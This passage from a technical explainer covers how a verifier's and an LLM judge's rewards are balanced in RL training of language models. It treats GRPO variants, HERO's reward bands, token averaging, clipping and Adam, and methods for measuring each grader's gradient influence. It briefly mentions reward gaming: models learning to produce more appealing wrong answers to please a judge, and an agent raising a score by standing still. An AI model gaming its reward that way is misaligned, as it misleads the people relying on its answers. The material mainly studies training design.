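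Hu and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of programming models, using seven rewards for each program, from valid syntax to passing all tests. CorrGRPO had the highest average accuracy over four benchmarks at every size. For the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, the averages were 51.5 percent for CorrGRPO, 48.9 for GDPO and 47.3 for GRPO. The comparison has one result per method and no mean-only run. CorrGRPO removes GRPO's sensitivity to a group's spread, much as mean-only advantages do, so the gain may not come from the correlations.

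### Making the judge depend on the verdict

A developer can also change the reward so that the judge's score counts only when the verifier gives a certain verdict. Liu and colleagues did this with their length reward, which the models learned so quickly that accuracy dropped early in training. Cutting its weight from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed how many responses exceeded the length limit. They then gave the length reward only to correct answers. With GDPO, a 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy rose from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, but the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2 to 12.3 percent.

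If a judge's score likewise counts only for correct answers, every response in an all-fail group gets zero reward and, again, zero advantage. The model therefore can't learn from the judge's scores to produce more appealing wrong answers. In all-correct groups, the judge's coefficient still cancels under GRPO, but the judge ranks only answers that have already passed the verifier.

This safeguard discards the judge's information about answers the verifier marks wrong, which is valuable when the verifier is too strict. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compared graders on answers to 250 mathematics problems that are hard to check automatically. The best rule-based checker never accepted a wrong answer but missed almost a third of the correct ones. With a low threshold, a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 92 percent of the correct answers but also 46 percent of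 the wrong ones.

Their method, HERO, sorts the responses in a group by the verifier's verdict and rescales the reward model's scores within each set. Wrong answers get rewards between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, and correct ones between $1-\beta$ and $1+\beta$. If both constants are 0.05, the reward model can still rank the wrong answers, but none gets more than 0.05, while every correct answer gets at least 0.95. Simply adding the reward model's score to the verifier's reward doesn't guarantee that correct answers rank higher, because the scores have no fixed range. With a coefficient of 0.1 on the score, a wrong answer that scores 11 points higher than a correct one would get a higher total reward.

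The bands work as intended in a mixed group. In the example with four correct answers, GRPO gives the correct ones advantages between 0.90 and 1.10. In a unanimous group, all rewards lie in one band, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the band's width just as it cancels a coefficient. If every answer is wrong, the highest-rated one would again get an advantage of 1.53, whether $\alpha$ is 0.05 or 0.2.

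HERO also weights each prompt by how much the reward model's scores vary across its responses. The weight lies between 0.5 and 2 and rises with their standard deviation $\sigma_u$:

$$w = 0.5 + \frac{1.5}{1 + e^{-5(\sigma_u - \bar\sigma)}},$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is a running average. This would counteract GRPO's habit of giving low-spread groups full weight. However, the published formula multiplies the rewards by $w$, and all responses to a prompt have the same $w$, so a later division by the group's standard deviation would cancel it. The weight can take effect only if the program applies it to the advantages or leaves out the division.

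Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems with easily checked answers. Average accuracy in percent was:

| Reward | Easy-to-check tests | Hard-to-check tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Verifier only | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |

HERO also had the best averages when trained on harder or mixed problems, and with a second base model. Without the prompt weights, it still reached 60.8 on the easy-to-check tests, so the bands account for more than half of the gain over the verifier. Narrow bands worked best on easy-to-check problems, and wider ones helped when the training set included problems that the verifier often fails to check correctly.

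Graded scores for wrong answers mattered more than graded scores for correct ones. This seems to contradict the dark-room experiments, where the harm from a second score came from groups in which every attempt failed, but the two scores were different. In the dark room, an agent could raise its prediction score by standing still. AceMath's scores at least partly track correctness, and some of the answers it ranked highly in an all-fail group may have been correct answers that the verifier missed.

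## Do larger advantages mean that more is learned from a grader?

Bands, weights and divisors all work by changing rewards or advantages. In a batch with equal numbers of groups like V and J, the choice of rule can move the judge's share of the advantage mass from under 1 percent to almost 99 percent, although the judge always scores half of the episodes:

| Rule | Typical advantage, verifier ÷ judge | Verifier's share of the mass | Judge's share of the mass |
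|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, any judge scale | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Dr. GRPO, judge marks out of 1 | 10.9 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Dr. GRPO, judge marks out of 10 | 1.09 | 54% | 46% |
| Dr. GRPO, judge marks out of 100 | 0.11 | 1.2% | 98.8% |
| PPO, perfect critic, whitened batch, judge marks out of 1 | 10.9 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| One divisor per grader, any judge scale | 1 | 50% | 50% |

The model does not necessarily learn from each grader in proportion to the size of its advantages. The training program multiplies each advantage by a gradient, averages over tokens or responses, ignores tokens whose probability has already moved too far, scales down the total gradient if it is too large, and passes the result to the Adam optimizer. Most of these steps can change how much each grader influences the model relative to the others.

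### Gradients that agree and gradients that cancel

Two graders can have the same advantage mass and still contribute very different amounts to the update. Suppose each scores 800 episodes, every advantage is 1 or −1, and every gradient has length 1. Both masses are 800. The judge's gradients point in unrelated directions, so the squared length of its total contribution is also about 800. In the verifier's episodes, each gradient has a component of 0.1 along one common direction, positive for correct answers and negative for wrong ones. That direction might correspond to a habit such as checking a result before answering. The small components add up across all 800 episodes, and the verifier's squared length is

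$$(800 \times 0.1)^2 + 800 \times 0.99 \approx 7{,}200,$$

nine times the judge's. With only eight episodes each, the two figures would be 8.6 and 8, so agreement matters more in larger batches.

Learning could equally favour the judge. If a judge scores a friendly tone higher on every prompt, its gradients may agree from prompt to prompt, while gradients from mathematics problems may agree less because each problem needs a different idea.

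The gradients also differ in size. At the model's output, a token's gradient shrinks as its probability approaches 1, because the probability can't rise much further. A response made of predictable tokens therefore changes the model less than a response made of unlikely tokens with the same advantage.

### Long and short responses

GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response and then over the responses, so every response has the same total weight. *DAPO* averages over all tokens in the group instead. It argues that GRPO's rule gives each token in a long response too little weight, so the model learns too little from long, good solutions and gets too small a penalty for long stretches of gibberish. *λ-GRPO* (2025) puts these rules and Dr. GRPO's into one formula. If response $i$ has $T_i$ tokens and the group's average length is $\bar T$, each token has the weight

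$$\frac{f_i}{\sum_j T_j}, \qquad f_i = \frac{\bar T}{T_i}\ \text{(GRPO)}, \quad 1\ \text{(DAPO)}, \quad \bar T\ \text{(Dr. GRPO)}.$$

For Dr. GRPO this simplifies to $1/G$, so a token's weight doesn't depend on length at all.

The rules have different effects when a verifier scores solutions of 4,000 tokens and a judge scores chat answers of 400. The table assumes equal advantages and token gradients of equal size in unrelated directions:

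| Averaging rule | Total token weight per response, mathematics to chat | Squared gradient length, mathematics to chat |
|---|---|---|
| Over each response (GRPO) | 1 to 1 | 1 to 10 |
| Over each group's tokens (DAPO) | 1 to 1 | 1 to 10 |
| Over the whole batch's tokens, or no length division (Dr. GRPO) | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

Equal token weight doesn't produce equally long gradients, because token gradients in unrelated directions cancel more when more of them are averaged. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) corrects for this when comparing responses by multiplying the length of each token-averaged gradient by $\sqrt{T}$. Under GRPO, the judge in this example has half of the mass but 91 percent of the squared gradient length. Averaging over the whole batch would reduce that to 9 percent without changing any advantages. If token gradients point in partly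 similar directions, the long solutions' share of the squared length increases under every rule.

Length also affects the balance between rewarding and penalizing. If a group has four correct answers of 500 tokens and four wrong ones of 1,500, averaging over tokens gives the wrong answers three quarters of the total weight. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) objects to this link between length and the sign of the advantage, but also to giving every response equal weight. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that averaging over tokens rewards length independently of correctness, while DAPO's developers saw responses grow unhealthily long when they averaged over responses. Both can happen, because weighting tokens equally strengthens the push towards longer answers when the good ones are long and the push away from them when the bad ones are long.

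### Two kinds of clipping

Ratio clipping stops a token's gradient once its probability has changed too much, often at 1.2 times its old value after a positive advantage and 0.8 times after a negative one. These limits don't depend on the advantage's size. When the program takes many steps on the same batch, tokens with larger advantages reach the limit sooner, so clipping narrows the difference in how much the model learns from each grader. It does little to narrow that difference when the program uses each episode only once, because an episode's own update can't trigger its limit.

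The limit also affects unlikely tokens more than likely ones. A token with a probability of 1 percent stops contributing to the gradient when its probability reaches 1.2 percent, while a token at 90 percent can never reach its upper limit, which would be 108 percent. A grader that favours unusual phrasing may therefore lose more of its gradient. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (MiniMax, 2026) describes an alternative that caps the probability ratio multiplying each token's gradient but keeps the gradient itself.

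Gradient clipping shortens the whole batch's gradient if its length exceeds a threshold. It multiplies both graders' contributions by the same factor, so it doesn't change their ratio within a step, but it can change the ratio of their totals over many steps. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the judge contributes a gradient of length 1 to each of ten batches. The verifier contributes nothing to the first nine and a gradient of length 10 to the last, at right angles to the judge's. Clipping shortens the last batch's gradient to about a tenth of its length, so the verifier's total falls from 10 to about 1, while the judge's falls only from 10 to about 9.1. A verifier on very hard problems comes closest to this case, because its few successes can have very large advantages.

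### What Adam can and cannot even out

For each parameter, Adam divides a running average $m$ of the summed gradient by $\sqrt v$, where $v$ is a running average of the gradient's square. This division cancels a factor common to all advantages but doesn't change the ratio between two graders' advantages.

*Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) proves that a task's scale cancels in parameters that only this task uses, such as a separate output layer, but a language model has no separate layers for verified and judged prompts. The scale would also cancel in the shared parameters if each task had its own copy of Adam. *Adaptive Scheduling for Multi-Task Learning* (2019) uses separate optimizers and sets the balance between tasks through their learning rates. With one optimizer per grader, a judge that marks out of 1 would have about the same influence under Dr. GRPO as one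 that marks out of 100. Each additional optimizer would need its own pair of running averages, which take 56 GB at 32-bit precision for a model with 7 billion parameters. An unreliable judge would also get full-sized steps, as it does with its own divisor.

*MAdam* (Liu, Saluja and colleagues, 2026) proves that an Adam step can worsen an objective that a step along the summed gradient would have improved. For example, a model with two parameters might have a verifier gradient of (1.8, 0.8) and a judge gradient of (0.2, −0.3), both pointing towards higher scores. Their sum is (2, 0.5). A small step along this sum raises the judge's score, because $0.2 \times 2 - 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ is positive. If the gradients are steady, Adam divides each component of the sum by its usual size and moves both parameters equally. The judge's score then falls, because its change is proportional to $0.2 -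 0.3 = -0.1$. The paper demonstrates such a reversal on a small artificial problem but doesn't test language models.

### Gradients measured on six datasets

Wu and colleagues measured how much gradients differed between tasks in real GRPO runs. They trained instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B on two mixtures of tasks. The first contained programming, the number puzzle Countdown, mathematics problems from the MATH collection, and questions about financial tables (FinQA). The second contained only mathematics, with basic arithmetic, MATH and the harder DeepScaleR problems. They sampled each task in a mixture with equal probability, so each supplied the same share of episodes on average.

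The squared length of a batch gradient is a poor estimate of the signal because it includes sampling noise. If $g$ is the expected gradient, $\hat g$ its estimate from $B$ episodes and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the single-episode gradients, then

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat g\rVert^2 = \lVert g\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{B}\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma).$$

Wu and colleagues split each batch into two halves and took the inner product of the halves' gradients. The noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other, so it cancels on average and leaves $\lVert g\rVert^2$. They used only the model's last attention block to save computation. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the same tasks also dominated in the first and middle blocks.

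In the 7-billion-parameter model, the squared gradient for programming was up to 15 times that for MATH. The squared gradient for arithmetic was up to 33 times that for the other mathematics tasks, which makes the gradient itself up to about 5.7 times as long. The model did not learn correspondingly more from either task. Programming had one of the smallest increases in training reward, and arithmetic had the smallest after the first half of training.

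Within a single task, larger average advantages went with larger gradients, but this relationship disappeared across tasks. For example, MATH had much smaller gradients than FinQA at the same average advantage. Advantage size can therefore help track one grader on one task over time, but it is a poor basis for comparing a verifier on mathematics with a judge on chat.

The trained models answered 96 to nearly 100 percent of arithmetic test problems correctly, so they had little left to gain, which explains part of the arithmetic result. GRPO also enlarges the gradients of easy problems. With 16 responses per prompt, as in these runs, it multiplies the gradient of the success rate by about 3.6 if every problem has a success rate of 98 percent, and by about 1.9 at 50 percent. That difference would make the squared gradient about 3.5 times as large at 98 percent as at 50 percent, far less than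 33 times.

Wu and colleagues explain the rest through curvature. For a well-behaved objective $J$ with maximum $J^*$,

$$2\mu \le \frac{\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2}{J^* - J} \le 2\beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\beta$ are constants that describe how sharply the objective curves. Within one task, the squared gradient therefore shrinks roughly in line with the room for improvement. Another task can have constants 100 times as large, and then its squared gradient could be four times as large with only a twenty-fifth as much left to gain. Language-model training doesn't meet these conditions exactly, so the bound illustrates how the mismatch can arise but doesn't prove that it arose this way.

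They also tried giving tasks with larger gradients more of the batch. Average test accuracy fell in five of six comparisons, by 0.4 to 3.7 points, and rose by 0.9 points in the sixth. Each comparison has only one result per method, but the results give no reason to think that a task with a large gradient should get more training.

All the rewards came from rules, which gave 0 for a wrong format, 0.1 for the right format with a wrong answer, and 1 for a correct answer. The experiment shows that gradients can differ greatly even when every grader is a verifier. It doesn't show whether a judge's gradients tend to be larger or smaller.

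### A verifier and a reward model in one run

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, did mix the two kinds of grader. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base using PPO with a critic, on 5,000 prompts per run. In one run, half of the prompts were competition mathematics, scored 0 or 1 by a verifier, and half were chat, scored by a reward model. The reward model has a wider scale, so they divided its scores by 20. Another run used the same prompts but let the reward model score both halves. The results are in percent, with AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measuring open-ended answers:

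| Training | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics only, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Half verifier, half reward model | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Same prompts, reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat only, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Replacing the verifier with the reward model on the mathematics half lowered the score by 2.4 points on MATH500 and 1.2 on AIME. A second run of the reward-model version, with a different random seed, scored 80.6 and 14.4. The two runs differ by 2.0 and 1.5 points, so chance could explain drops of this size. The 7.5-point gain on AlpacaEval is harder to attribute to chance, since both runs scored 52.5.

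It isn't clear that the mathematics half caused that gain, because the divisor of 20 also changed the weight of the chat half. Suppose the reward model's scores for one prompt have a spread of 4 points, and the verifier has a success rate of 50 percent. The reward model's scores would have 98 percent of the mass before division by 20 and 14 percent after it. When the reward model scores everything, both halves share one scale, so this imbalance doesn't arise. The comparison includes no run with a different divisor, so it can't separate the effect of the grader from the effect of its weight.

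The table also shows that accuracy on a grader's own subject is a poor measure of how much was learned from that grader. Only 4.4 percent of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics, yet training on them with the reward model alone raised MATH500 by 7.6 points. The verifier alone raised it by 8.2 points, and the mixture raised it by 9.4. Removing the verifier from the mixture therefore reduces the gain by 1.8 points, and removing the reward model reduces it by 1.2. These reductions add up to only 3.0 of the 9.4 points because either grader can produce most of the improvement alone. Little of the improvement came from better formatting, since reasoning errors fell from 26.6 percent to about 20 percent in both single-grader runs.

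It is still an open question how a judge's share of the mass translates into a share of the gradient in a mixed run. Yin and colleagues do not report gradient norms by grader, and Wu and colleagues measured gradients but had no judge. MiniMax trains on reasoning, coding, agent and general tasks together and adjusts the proportions from stage to stage, but its account of the algorithm gives no gradient shares either.

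### Measuring a grader's influence

Episode share is the easiest figure to report because the training program already records which grader scored each response. However, it doesn't account for silent groups, in which every response receives the same score. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Task GRPO* that the frequency of silent groups varies widely between tasks, so giving a weak task more prompts may hardly increase its share of the gradient. Their training program refills the batch task by task until the groups with unequal scores match the intended proportions. Combined with adaptive task weights, this raised accuracy on the worst task by 6 percentage points over DAPO. The method still counts groups, so it treats a judge's group with a tiny spread of scores like any other.

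Advantage mass share is almost as easy to compute. The program squares the final advantages, after any whitening, and adds them up by grader. The result shows silent groups, mismatched scales and the effect of every divisor. It doesn't distinguish real differences in quality from a judge's errors, and it leaves out everything that happens after the advantages are computed. A developer whose graders score responses of very different lengths should also log the token weights.

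To measure gradient norm share, the program has to store each grader's gradient separately before adding them. This needs little extra computation if it processes one grader's episodes after the other's, but a second gradient for a model with 7 billion parameters takes 28 GB at 32-bit precision. Measuring the gradients in a single block of the model takes much less memory. Noise can hide the difference between graders. If the true squared lengths are 4 and 1 and noise adds 20 to each, the measured shares are 53 and 47 percent instead of 80 and 20. Splitting each grader's episodes into halves removes this bias, but the estimates fluctuate so much that Wu and colleagues averaged them over many steps. Under GRPO, gradient size can also change for a trivial reason, since, as *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) points out, the size of a step's gradient follows the number of groups whose scores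 vary.

Norms don't show whether the graders help or hinder each other. Inner products do. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) applies a method called TracIn to reinforcement learning, which estimates a training example's effect on a chosen quantity by multiplying the learning rate by the inner product of their gradients. Applied to whole graders, with Adam's scaling included, the effect of grader $j$'s episodes on grader $k$'s average score is roughly

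$$\eta\, g_k^\top M^{-1} g_j,$$

where $M$ is a diagonal matrix of Adam's $\sqrt v$ values. In the two-parameter example, the judge's own episodes raise its score by $0.20\,\eta$, while the verifier's lower it by $0.30\,\eta$. The estimate applies to one small step and ignores momentum. It needs the same separate gradients as the norms.

Leaving a grader out is the only one of these methods that measures what the trained model can do, and it takes by far the most compute. One run by Yin and colleagues took 20 to 27 GPU-hours. In *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), training a similar-sized model on five domains took about 10,000 GPU-hours, so leaving out each domain in turn could take around 40,000. Every version also needs several seeds, since the two seeds Yin and colleagues ran differed by up to 4 points on one test.

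Even this result depends on what replaces the missing grader. If other prompts fill its places in the batch, the result includes their effect too. If the batch shrinks instead, Adam gradually enlarges the remaining grader's steps. Under Dr. GRPO, a judge with 0.8 percent of the mass would get nearly full-sized updates once the verifier was gone, so a good result without the verifier wouldn't show that the model had learned much from the judge in the mixture. A test that needs less compute is to copy the model and optimizer in the middle of a run, set one grader's advantages to zero in the copy, and compare it with the original after a few dozen steps. Adam's running averages change less in that time, so the comparison stays closer to the original mixture, but it can't show effects that take hundreds of steps to appear.
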